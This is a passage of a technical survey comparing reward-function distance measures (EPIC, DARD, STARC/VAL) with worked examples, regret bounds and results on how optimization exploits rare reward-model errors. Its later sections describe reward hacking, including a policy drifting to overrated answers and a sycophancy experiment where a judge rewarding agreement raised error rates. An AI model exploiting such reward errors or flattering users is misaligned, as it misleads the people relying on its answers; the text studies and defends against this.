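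The grid of actions becomes impractical as actions gain components. Eight values for each of seven motors would give about two million actions and more than four trillion pairs for every transition. A tester would have to sample actions at random instead, which would add some noise. Wulfe and colleagues note that fewer samples would also be enough for the last average.

Nyanhongo and colleagues compute DARD without a transition model, using the states that followed s and s′ in stored data. This suits datasets that record a reward for each observed transition but include no reward function that could be evaluated on other transitions. In such datasets, however, many of the pairs needed for the last term have no recorded reward, and without them shaping doesn't fully cancel. In their worst-case analysis, the bound on the leftover shaping for DARD is two-thirds of the bound for EPIC, and the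 bound for SRRD is one-third of EPIC's. They caution that these bounds are conservative and may not predict how the methods rank in practice.

### A robot in a row of five cells

A small example shows how the two methods can rank the same rewards differently. A robot lives in a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. At each step it moves left, stays or moves right, and if it moves into a wall it remains where it is. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in cell 4 and 0 otherwise. There are two candidate rewards:

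- Reward A equals the true reward, except that it is 15 too high for jumping from cell 0 to cell 4 or from cell 4 to cell 0.
- Reward B equals the true reward plus 1.1 for every step that ends in cell 0.

The robot can never make the jumps on which reward A is wrong, so a policy optimized for A is also optimal under the true reward. Starting in the middle cell, it reaches cell 4 on its second step and stays there, which earns 99 over 100 steps. A policy optimized for B goes left, because B gives 108.9 for 99 steps that end in cell 0 and only 99 for the same number that end in cell 4. The true return of this policy is 0. Any useful comparison should therefore place A closer to the true reward than B.

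This example uses γ = 1, treats all states and actions as equally likely in the averages, and gives equal weight to the 13 possible moves (five ways to stay and eight ways to change cells). For the move from cell 3 to cell 4 under reward A, EPIC uses three averages. The rewards for going from cell 4 to each of the five cells are 15, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 3.2. The mean reward from cell 3 is 0.2, and the mean over all 25 pairs of cells is 1.4. The canonical value is therefore 1 + 3.2 − 0.2 − 1.4 = 2.6. Under the true reward, all three means are 0.2, so the canonical value is 1 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8.

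DARD uses only nearby cells for the same move. From cell 4, the three actions lead to cells 3, 4 and 4, with a mean reward of 2/3. From cell 3, they lead to cells 2, 3 and 4, with a mean reward of 1/3. The last term is the mean reward over the nine pairs from cell 2, 3 or 4 to cell 3, 4 or 4, which is 2/3. The transformed value is 1 + 2/3 − 1/3 − 2/3 = 2/3 for both reward A and the true reward.

The same calculation for all 13 moves gives these values:

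| Move | EPIC: true reward | EPIC: A | EPIC: B | DARD: true reward and A | DARD: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0 → 1 | −0.2 | −4.4 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 1 → 0 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 1 → 1 and 1 → 2 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.37 |
| 2 → 1, 2 → 2 and 2 → 3 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 → 2 and 3 → 3 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −0.42 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
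| 3 → 4 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 → 3 | −0.2 | −4.4 | −0.42 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 4 → 4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, and the Pearson distance follows from ρ as before. The next table lists the covariances and variances multiplied by 169, the square of the number of moves, which avoids awkward fractions and leaves ρ unchanged.

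| Comparison with the true reward | Covariance | Variance, true reward | Variance, candidate | ρ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, reward A | 61 | 22 | 568 | 0.546 | 0.477 |
| EPIC, reward B | 17.6 | 22 | 39.82 | 0.595 | 0.450 |
| DARD, reward A | 15.78 | 15.78 | 15.78 | 1 | 0 |
| DARD, reward B | 15.66 | 15.78 | 34.62 | 0.670 | 0.406 |

EPIC places the harmless reward slightly farther from the true reward than the ruinous one, while DARD orders them correctly. Reward A's errors never enter DARD's calculation because they occur only on jumps of four cells. Jumps in DARD's last term span at most three cells, since S′ is at most one cell from s, s is at most one cell from s′, and s′ is at most one cell from S″.

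In this row, 12 of the 25 pairs of cells are impossible moves, so nearly half the pairs in EPIC's averages are impossible. DARD's averages for leaving s and s′ contain no impossible pairs. In DARD's last term, about 22% of the pairs are impossible, averaged over the 13 possible moves.

EPIC misranks the two rewards only when the errors in reward A exceed about 11, or eleven times the largest true reward. If the errors were 10 instead of 15, EPIC's distance for A would be 0.442, just under B's, and the ranking would be correct. The example proves that EPIC can misrank rewards this way, but how often it does depends on how badly real networks extrapolate. A defender of EPIC could also reply that reward A is dangerous, because if someone opened a passage between the two ends of the row, A's policy would go back and forth through it forever.

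### Where the remaining errors can enter

DARD can fail in the same way as EPIC if the errors lie slightly closer to the possible moves. Suppose reward A is 15 too high on the four jumps of three cells (0 to 3, 3 to 0, 1 to 4 and 4 to 1), instead of on the jumps of four. Reward A is still exact on every possible move, and its policy still earns 99. But it is now wrong on one in nine of the pairs in DARD's last term for each move between cells 1 and 2 or between cells 2 and 3. Its DARD distance rises from 0 to 0.517, above reward B's 0.406, and its EPIC distance is 0.628.

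Wulfe and colleagues write that, given the correct transition model, DARD identifies two rewards as equivalent if they agree on all realizable transitions. This modified example shows that the claim is too strong, because the last term can pick up disagreements on transitions that are only close to realizable. They argue that learned rewards are fairly insensitive to this in practice. The transformation doesn't guarantee that, but it is plausible where a network's errors grow gradually with distance from its training data, since the errors should then be smaller on a jump of three steps than on one across the whole room.

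A transition can also be possible but unlike anything in the training data. Wulfe and colleagues say that DARD evaluates learned rewards only close to their training distribution, but the transition model ensures only that most of the transitions are close to possible ones. They choose actions that cover the whole permitted range, because a policy may try any of them while it is learning. If the training data came from an expert who makes only small, careful movements, the large movements in this range would be possible but absent from the data, and the learned reward's values for them could be as arbitrary as its values for teleportation. The problem is largely absent from their experiments, because the training and test transitions came from the same policies.

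Unlike teleportation, these movements are possible, and a policy will make them if the learned reward wrongly favors them, so a comparison should reflect the error. DARD therefore leaves some unreliable values in the comparison. Most of those it removes could not affect the policy while the dynamics stay the same.

DARD also needs a sensible coverage distribution. If an expert's run from the middle (2 to 3, 3 to 4, and then staying in 4) replaces the 13 moves in the five-cell example, both methods give reward B a distance of zero. B's mistake is at the other end of the row, which neither the expert's run nor DARD's samples around it reach. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that DARD is sensitive to the choice of coverage because its samples cluster tightly around the covered transitions. This clustering is also a problem when time steps are very short, because neighboring transitions then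 have nearly identical rewards and small errors stand out.

Even when coverage is broad and the transition model is exact, the size of the DARD distance is a poor guide to the harm. Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound for DARD. If the bonus for ending in cell 0 were 0.9 instead of 1.1, reward B's DARD distance would fall only from 0.406 to 0.360, but the optimal policy for reward B would turn around, go to cell 4 and earn 99 instead of 0.

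## The case for counting only differences that change the order of policies

DARD removes most, but not all, impossible transitions from a comparison. *STARC* argues that none of them should count. It treats two rewards as equivalent exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. No policy can make an impossible transition, so the reward for such a transition cannot change any policy's return.

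The criterion covers all policies, not just the optimal ones, so a learned reward that identifies the best policy but ranks two mediocre ones in the wrong order counts as different from the true reward.

### Redistributing reward over next states

*STARC* relies on a theorem that only three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the order of policies: positive rescaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in their work on ambiguous rewards, can alter the reward of individual transitions as long as each action in each state keeps the same average reward over the possible next states.

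Suppose the door between the hall and the study sticks, so that the tea robot gets through on 80% of its attempts and stays in the hall on the other 20%. These three rewards differ only by S′-redistribution:

| Result of trying the door | Probability | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot enters the study | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Robot stays in the hall | 0.2 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
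| Robot appears in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | −500 | 1,000 |
| Average per attempt | | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The robot can only choose whether to try the door, and an attempt is worth 8 on average under all three rewards. This includes Reward 3, even though it rewards the robot only when the door sticks. The values in the kitchen row can be anything, because they have zero weight in the average. EPIC and DARD cancel shaping but not this kind of change, so they can report a difference between rewards that rank every policy alike.

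Most of the numbers in a reward function are irrelevant to the order of policies. With 32 states and four actions, a reward has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 values. By the general count in *STARC*, removing shaping and S′-redistribution leaves 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions.

### Value-adjusted levelling

The framework covers a family of distances. They all rewrite each reward in a standard form, divide the result by its size and measure how far apart the two results are. For the rewriting step, *STARC* proposes Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). The tester picks any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and uses it for both rewards. V(s) is the average discounted return from state s under π, calculated with the reward being rewritten. The new form is

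c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ is the state that the environment produces after action a in state s. The right-hand side does not depend on s′, so every next state gets the same value. This value is known as the advantage of the action: how much more the agent earns by taking a once and then following π than by following π from the start.

S′-redistribution has no effect on the result because only averages over real next states enter the formula. Shaping cancels because it lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s). The tea robot with its original, reliable door provides a check, with γ = 0.9 and π always moving on:

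| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | VAL form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the kitchen | 0 | 2 | −0.9 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Wait in the hall | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Hall to study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward, V is 9 in the kitchen and 10 in the hall. Under the shaped reward, V is 29 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. Waiting in the kitchen is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 under the original reward and 2 + 0.9 × 29 − 29 = −0.9 under the shaped reward. This matches the regret of 0.9 the robot incurs by waiting once before it delivers the tea.

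*STARC* remarks in its appendix that V could be calculated in a different environment, chosen to make the calculation easy. This works for shaping but not for S′-redistribution. If the other environment allows a transition that is impossible in the one of interest, that transition's reward affects V and, through it, the comparison. So the tester has to calculate V under the dynamics of the environment of interest.

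The standard version of the distance in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses Euclidean length for the last two steps and halves the result to give a scale from 0 to 1. It replaces VAL with the smallest of all the rewards that differ from the original only by shaping and S′-redistribution. This is convenient for proofs, but *STARC* says it takes too much computation for experiments. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), 0 on this scale means nearly the same order of policies, 1 means nearly the opposite order, and 0.5 means the rewards are roughly orthogonal. With Euclidean length, the figure for orthogonal rewards should be 0.71, as for the Pearson distance, because two perpendicular arrows of length 1 are √2 apart and the distance is then halved.

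### Regret bounds in both directions

Write J₁(π) for the average return of policy π under reward R₁, and J₂(π) for its return under R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U (max J₁ − min J₁) d(R₁, R₂).

The left-hand side is the loss under R₁ from replacing π₁ with a policy that scores at least as high under R₂. The term in brackets is the gap between the best and worst achievable return. Soundness therefore means that if the distance is small, the loss must be small relative to this gap.

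A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L (max J₁ − min J₁) d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness means that a large distance is never a false alarm, because some replacement that R₂ approves of really would be costly. (The full definition adds a condition for rewards under which all policies tie.)

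*STARC* proves that every distance in its family is both sound and complete when states and actions are finite. It also proves that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors, and concludes that nobody should expect to improve on the family substantially. The proof doesn't rule out improvements that matter in practice. The constants U and L, which relate distance to loss, depend on the environment, and the theorems do not give their size, so a distance of 0.1 cannot be converted directly into a loss. Two distances that agree up to constant factors can also rank the same pair of learned rewards differently.

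### Why the angle between rewards matters

A policy's return can be separated into a part that depends only on the policy and a part that depends only on the reward. For each transition, add up the probabilities that the policy makes it at step 0, 1, 2 and so on, weighting step t by γᵗ. The resulting list of numbers, η, is the policy's occupancy measure, and the return is

J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′).

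For the direct tea delivery, η is 1 for the move from kitchen to hall and 0.9 for the move from hall to study, so the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot waits once in the kitchen, η for the move from hall to study falls to 0.81 and the return falls to 8.1. An impossible transition has an η of zero under every policy, so its reward never affects the return.

Each policy is now a point, and together the points fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward is a direction in the same space, and one policy beats another if it lies farther in that direction. Some parts of a reward are perpendicular to the space that the shape occupies. These parts add the same amount, possibly zero, to every policy's return, and the standard form removes them.

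Suppose for simplicity that the set of policies is a disc and that the remaining directions of R₁ and R₂ differ by an angle θ of at most 90 degrees. The worst mistake involves two policies at opposite ends of a diameter perpendicular to R₂. They tie under R₂, but under R₁ they differ by a fraction sin θ of the range of returns, which is 17% at 10 degrees and 100% at 90 degrees. Real sets of policies are less regular than a disc, so the angle determines the worst-case loss only up to constants.

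However, the worst case may involve policies that nobody would use. Gleave and colleagues' example, in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent can choose any of the three states at each step, and their true rewards are 10, 9 and 0. The losses below are percentages of the range of true returns, and the distance uses VAL with a uniformly random policy and the halved Euclidean length.

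| Reward | A | B | C | Loss from its optimal policy | Worst-case loss | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Candidate 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0% | 99% | 0.82 |
| Candidate 2 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 19% | 0.09 |

Candidate 1 leads to the right choice after full optimization, yet it is much farther from the true reward than candidate 2. In its worst case, one policy always chooses C, and the other chooses A nine times out of ten and B otherwise. Both policies earn 9 per step under candidate 1, but their true returns per step are 0 and 9.9. Candidate 2 is the safer reward if A might become unavailable or if training might stop early. If neither is likely, choosing by distance selects the wrong candidate. *STARC* acknowledges that its definition of regret is fairly strong and suggests weaker criteria as future work.

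### The objections to EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' regret bound is proportional to the size of the reward function. *STARC* extends this bound from optimal policies to all pairs of policies, but argues that losses should not be judged against the size of the reward function. A loss of 1 is minor if achievable returns span a range of 1,000, but nearly total if they span a range of 1.1. The size of a reward function also depends on rewards that no policy can collect.

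Two rewards can have a small EPIC distance even when they rank all policies in opposite orders. In the row of five cells, suppose one reward gives 1 for every step that ends in cell 4, and another gives −1. Their rankings are opposite, and their EPIC distance is 1. With the earlier settings, adding 15 to both rewards for the impossible jumps between cells 0 and 4 reduces the distance to 0.20, and adding 150 reduces it to 0.02. The rankings are still opposite, and the range of returns has not changed. The regret bound remains true, but only because the size of the reward grows as the distance shrinks. *STARC* uses a similar construction to prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment.

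A defender of EPIC could again reply that both rewards would lead to the same behavior if someone opened a passage between the ends of the row. The objection is therefore much weaker when the dynamics may change.

*STARC* also gives an example that this defense does not cover. Suppose that only one action in one state is ever rewarded, with 1 if it leads to state x and 0.1 if it leads to state y. A second reward swaps the two numbers. In any environment where the action can lead to x or y, both rewards favor taking it as early and as often as possible, and in any other environment both are always zero. The two rewards therefore rank all policies the same way in every possible environment, but their EPIC distance is positive because rescaling and shaping cannot turn one into the other.

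### The objections to DARD

*STARC* criticizes DARD for lacking a regret bound and for the form of its transformation. The transformation's last term depends on s and s′ together, so the transformed reward is generally not a shaped version of the original. *STARC* leaves open whether the two rewards rank policies in the same order. The five-cell example shows that they may not. Staying in cell 2 and staying in cell 3 both earn nothing under the true reward, but the transformed reward is 0 for cell 2 and −0.33 for cell 3. This doesn't by itself make DARD's distances wrong, because nobody trains a policy on the transformed reward. But it does mean that a regret bound for DARD would need a different kind of proof from the one that works for STARC distances.

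The other objection is that impossible transitions can still influence the result, as the modified five-cell example illustrated. *STARC* supports this with an environment of three states and two actions, in which both actions lead from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. Two rewards are zero on all these transitions. On impossible transitions, the first reward gives 1 for one action and 0 for the other, while the second reward does the reverse. All policies earn zero under both rewards, but *STARC* states that the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive.

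The counterexample depends on a change to DARD's definition. *STARC* restates the method with s and s′ drawn independently, so most of the transitions it compares are impossible. With uniform draws and γ = 0.9, the distance is 0.998, close to the maximum. But Wulfe and colleagues define DARD for states and actions that jointly follow a coverage distribution, and their experiments take that distribution from the runs of a policy. In this cycle, those runs contain only possible transitions. For the move from state 1 to state 2, S′ is state 2 and S″ is state 3, so even the last term uses a possible transition. Both transformed rewards are zero everywhere. Their correlation is undefined because neither varies, but nothing in the calculation distinguishes them. The counterexample therefore does not work against DARD as Wulfe and colleagues use it.

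The objection holds once the environment has a fork. Suppose a robot at the fork can enter a left or a right corridor. Each corridor leads only to its own room, and each room leads back to the fork. The true reward is 1 for entering the left corridor and 0 otherwise. A second reward is the same, except that it gives 2 for an impossible jump from the right corridor to the left room.

For the move from the fork to the left corridor, DARD predicts that the robot could have gone from the fork into either corridor, and that it will go from the left corridor to the left room. The last term pairs each corridor with the left room, so half of it is the reward for the impossible jump from the right corridor to the left room. The transformed value falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.9 × 2/2 = −0.4. Over the six possible moves, weighted equally, the DARD distance between the two rewards is 0.66. Their VAL forms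 are identical, so any STARC distance based on VAL is 0. Forks are common, and a better choice of coverage distribution would not remove the problem, because this one already contains no impossible transitions.

### A test in random environments

*STARC* tested these arguments on a large scale in 192 randomly generated environments, each with 32 states and four actions. The generation procedure makes about 84% of transitions virtually impossible, so in most environments an action has a real chance of leading to only a few states. Each environment had 16 pairs of random rewards. Two random rewards are nearly always unrelated, so *STARC* moved from one reward of each pair to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step, for a total of 49,152 comparisons.

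For each pair of rewards, they calculated the optimal policy for each one, measured its regret under the other reward as a share of the achievable range, and averaged the two. They then correlated this average with 222 measures, which combined six ways of rewriting a reward (including leaving it unchanged) with various ways of measuring size and distance. When size and distance were both measured with Euclidean length, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL.

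These figures count all transitions equally, including nearly impossible ones. Other versions weight each transition by its probability given the state and action, which is closer to how their designers use EPIC and DARD.

| Rewriting method | All transitions equal, Euclidean | Weighted by the dynamics, Euclidean | Best version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
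| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

Weighting closes more than half of the gap between VAL and each of the two older methods, so much of VAL's lead came from the choice of transitions to compare rather than from a better way of canceling shaping. The best measure, the version of VAL that skips the average over next states, is not a STARC distance. *STARC* reports that eight of the ten best measures used full VAL, but those eight give only two distinct correlations, each listed four times under different names. They repeat because VAL gives every next state the same value, so weighting makes no difference with the measures of size and distance that these eight use.

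Nyanhongo and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal, which fits the weighted figures better than the unweighted ones. The choice of how to measure size and distance can matter more than the choice of how to rewrite the reward. VAL's correlation ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 across the versions that included normalization. The results have no confidence intervals, so differences of about 0.01 are hard to interpret.

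The rewards in this experiment were generated rather than learned, so they contain no extrapolation errors. The method of generating them probably also favored EPIC and DARD. When one reward changes into another in equal steps, its values on possible and impossible transitions change at the same rate, so disagreement on impossible transitions predicts disagreement on possible ones reasonably well. It stops being a good predictor when a neural network is accurate on possible transitions but wildly wrong on impossible ones, which can happen with learned rewards.

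### Estimating the distance in a larger task

In small environments, a program can calculate VAL exactly. For larger ones, *STARC* trains a neural network to estimate V and samples transitions to estimate sizes and distances. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating V is iterative and can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is supposed to avoid. Estimating V at least doesn't require searching for a better policy, and the same recorded runs of π can be used for every reward. But the estimate has to be accurate, and the one test in a continuous task suggests that this is difficult.

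The task was Reacher, in which a simulated robotic arm moves its tip to a target. Four rewards were compared with the task's own reward. The distance between rewards was not halved this time, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Relation to the task's reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | Equivalent | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second peak | Adds a less important second target | Small | 1.26 |
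| Random | Unrelated | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative | Exact opposite | 2 | 1.71 |

The distances are in the correct order, but they place an equivalent reward almost halfway to the opposite one. *STARC* attributes this to a sum of absolute values that makes all noise positive. That would explain why the shaped copy's distance is too high, but not why the negative reward's distance is too low. Independent errors in the two rewritten rewards would explain both, because they weaken any correlation, positive or negative, and move every distance toward 1.41. With that much noise, the method could probably distinguish a good reward from a terrible one, but not two fairly good ones from each other.

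The appendix also describes a reward that equals the task's reward on possible transitions and is random on impossible ones. This reward would have directly tested the claim that values on impossible transitions have no effect, but the published distances do not include it.

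## The case for testing rewards where an optimized policy will go

STARC distances depend on the worst mistake over all pairs of policies, including pairs that no training run would produce. A narrower approach is to examine the policy that results from training on the learned reward. On this view, the main danger is a possible transition that is rare in the data and that the learned reward overrates. A random test sample will probably miss it, but optimization will tend to lead the policy to it. So either the tester should test the reward where the optimized policy goes, or the developer should keep the policy within the region already tested.

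### How optimization amplifies a rare error

Language models are a convenient case because a simple formula describes the optimized policy. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action. Developers usually maximize the average learned reward minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, which is the model before this training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new policy's answers, where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the new policy and the reference. This β is a temperature, unrelated to the earlier β for a judge's reliability.

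At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Researchers call this an exponential tilt of the reference.

Suppose every answer to a prompt has a true reward of 0, and the learned reward is correct for all but one answer, which it overrates by 7. If the reference gives that answer with probability 0.001, the mean error on the reference's answers is only 0.007. But at β = 1, the tilt gives that answer a weight of 0.001 × e⁷ = 1.097, against 0.999 for all the others combined, so the optimized policy chooses it 1.097/2.096 = 52% of the time.

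| β | Share of the overrated answer | Mean error on the policy's answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.007 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 52% | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 7.0 | 6.9 |

This answer is no worse than the others, so the policy loses no true reward by choosing it. If the answer's true reward were −3 and its learned reward still 7, the mean error on the reference's answers would be 0.010, and the policy's average true reward would fall from −0.003 to −1.57.

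A rarer answer needs a larger error to have the same effect. An answer with probability p must score about β ln(1/p) above the rest to make up about half of the policy's output. For a one-in-a-million answer at β = 1, that gap is 13.8, and an error of that size adds only 0.000014 to the mean error. So no threshold on mean error rules out this failure unless the reward's error on any single answer is bounded.

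### When low test error guarantees low regret

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a bound that separates the learned reward's error on its training distribution from the policy's shift away from that distribution. For any policy π, the average learned reward and the average true reward differ by at most C(π)ε. Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on its training distribution, and C(π) is the root-mean-square, over the same distribution, of the ratio between the policy's probability and the training probability. C(π) is 1 if the two distributions are the same, and it grows when the policy favors answers that are rare in the data. The bound requires C(π) to be finite, so the training distribution must include every answer the policy can give.

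In the example, ε is 0.221 and C at β = 1 is 16.6, so the bound is 3.665. The actual gap is 3.663, so the bound can be almost exact when one rare answer accounts for all the error.

Regret compares two policies, so bounding it requires applying the single-policy bound to each. Let π̂ be the best policy under the learned reward and π* the best under the true reward. The true value of π* exceeds its learned value by at most C(π*)ε. That learned value is no higher than the learned value of π̂, which exceeds the true value of π̂ by at most C(π̂)ε. The regret is therefore at most (C(π*) + C(π̂))ε. If training includes a KL penalty, the same argument applies to the penalized objective, because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward.

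This gives a guarantee for any fixed training distribution that gives every answer a probability of at least m. C is then at most 1/√m for every policy, and regret is at most 2ε/√m. A small enough error therefore ensures low regret, but if m is one in a million, the bound guarantees regret below 0.1 only if ε is below 0.00005. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write more than 10⁴⁶⁹ different 100-token answers, so m would be below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹ and the guarantee would have no practical value.

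No fixed error level, however low, ensures low regret for every training distribution. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 0.99, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives 1 to an answer whose true reward is 0. If that answer has probability 0.0001 in the data, then ε is only 0.01. But a policy that maximizes the learned reward will always give this answer, so its true reward will be 0 and its regret as large as possible.

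A KL penalty helps if rewards are bounded. Suppose the training answers come from the reference policy, and the highest and lowest values of each reward differ by at most S. The tilt then multiplies the probability of any answer by at most exp(S/β), so C is at most exp(S/(2β)), and regret in the penalized objective is at most 2exp(S/(2β))ε. This holds however rare the overrated answers are. But the factor in front of ε grows quickly as β falls. With S = 1, the factor is about 3.3 at β = 1, 300 at β = 0.1 and 44,000 at β = 0.05. A KL penalty therefore makes test error informative only if the penalty is strong relative to the range of rewards.

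### What a low temperature costs in data

These bounds take the error as given. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) study how a network's error and the temperature together determine the true reward of the tilted policy. In their model, each input is a list of normally distributed random numbers, and the true reward depends only on the input's position along one hidden direction. A two-layer network finds this direction and then fits how the reward varies along it. The fit weights each example by exp(label/β), so errors on highly rewarded inputs count more, as they will after optimization.

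Higuchi and colleagues' bound on the policy's shortfall has one part that shrinks and a learning part that grows as the temperature β falls toward its desired low value. If the reward has a quadratic peak, the component of the learning part due to limited data is proportional to β^(−1.375) n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples. Halving β would then require about 45 times as many samples to keep this component constant, even ignoring the coverage factor that multiplies it. They therefore suggest setting a tolerance for the learning part and using the desired temperature only if the learning part stays within that tolerance.

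These are upper bounds for an idealized model with normally distributed inputs and perfect policy optimization. They support the claim that stronger optimization needs a more accurate reward, but the factor of 45 is not a prediction for real systems.

Weighting by labels can also miss answers that the learned reward overrates. In the earlier example, all true rewards are equal, so accurate labels would give the overrated answer no extra weight, while weights based on the learned reward would give it about half of the total. Higuchi and colleagues analyze weights of this second kind, taken from an earlier, imperfect reward. Their bound becomes worse because the weights can concentrate on a narrow region that the earlier reward favors, leaving fewer effective samples elsewhere.

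### Two failures in the maze

Gleave and colleagues built the Mirage reward for the PointMaze task with a false peak that is rarely visited, an error that a distance between rewards can miss. The table compares Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward with that of Regress, the learned reward with the smallest distance under ordinary coverage.

| Coverage distribution | Mirage | Regress |
|---|---|---|
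| Random policy | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Expert | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| Mixture of random and expert | 0.397 | 0.026 |
| Shuffled | 0.042 | 0.128 |
| Ind | 0.00006 | 0.398 |
| Jail | 0.00003 | 0.705 |
| Wrong corner | 0.00005 | 0.206 |

Policies trained on Mirage did far worse than those trained on Regress, even though a tester would prefer Mirage under six of the seven distributions. The 95% interval for Mirage's distance under random coverage is wide, from 0.003 to 0.035, presumably because few samples land near the false peak and their number varies from batch to batch.

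The results for Ind and Shuffled are evidence against simply broadening the test. Both distributions contain many physically impossible transitions, but neither puts enough weight near the mirage to reveal the error. The mixture reveals it because the expert's actions take the agent around the wall and random actions then take it away from the goal. A suitable mixture is easier to choose in a small maze with a known trap than when the location of the error is unknown. Training a policy on the reward is a more reliable way to search for the error.

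This is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, because a policy optimal for Mirage goes to a region that most of these distributions barely include.

The two adversarial rewards, AIRL SO and AIRL SA, failed in another way. The policies trained alongside them, known as generators, did well, but policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did badly. A new policy acts poorly at first and has to learn from the rewards it receives, so testing on the final policy's transitions is not always enough. The test should also cover the transitions the policy makes during training.

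Gleave and colleagues' explanation was that the finished rewards were reasonable on the generators' transitions, but their other figures raise some doubt about this. On whole episodes by an expert, whose returns were similar to the generators', the Pearson distance between learned and true returns was 0.52 for AIRL SO and 0.72 for AIRL SA, equivalent to correlations of about 0.45 and −0.04. Shaping can distort such correlations, and an expert's returns may vary too little for the correlations to be informative. Still, the generators may instead have learned from the changing rewards during training, and the finished rewards alone may never have been sufficient to teach the task.

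### Collecting labels where the policy will go

If the reward function overrates answers that the reference policy rarely gives, having people label the reference's answers is an inefficient way to find the problem. In the tilting example, 100 draws from the reference have a 9.5% chance of including the overrated answer, while 10 draws from the optimized policy at β = 1 have a 99.9% chance.

A single round of labels from the optimized policy may not be enough. Suppose two answers each have probability 0.001 under the reference, and the learned reward overrates the first by 12 and the second by 7. At β = 1, the policy gives the first answer nearly all the time and the second less than 1% of the time. A hundred labeled samples would miss the second answer about half the time. If developers then correct only the first error and train again, the second answer rises to 52% of the output. They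 would have to repeat the training and labeling.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) proposes a way to cover such errors in one round. Developers start with a cheap judge, such as a language model that scores answers, and correct it with a few expert labels before training on it. To choose which answers to label, the method finds the highest probability each answer could have after optimization under any plausible corrected reward, then rescales these values to sum to one. Answers for labeling are drawn from the result, called the envelope distribution. It gives more weight to less likely answers than the policy optimized on the current judge does, including answers that may become common once other errors are gone.

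The method is based on a regret bound. Regret is at most 1/(2β) times a coverage factor times the variance of the remaining error under the labeling distribution, where β is the temperature (the paper uses β for its inverse). The coverage factor is the largest ratio of policy probability to labeling probability along a path from the policy for the corrected reward to the policy for the true one. The envelope minimizes the worst case of this factor if the true and corrected rewards are both close to the current judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this assumption. If the judge is very wrong, the envelope may miss its errors too.

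They also analyze a simple model in which the judge overrates K bad answers that together have probability q under the reference. Finding these answers by sampling from the reference takes on the order of (K/q) log K labels. Using the envelope takes about K log K, roughly a factor of 1/q fewer and the fewest possible for any sampling method.

An experiment on sycophancy gave similar figures. A language model answered 58 trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's answer, so the tilt could be computed exactly. Optimizing against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels for answers drawn from the original model, but it was 2.1% with 256 labels for answers drawn from the envelope. Labeling both answers to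 every question took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

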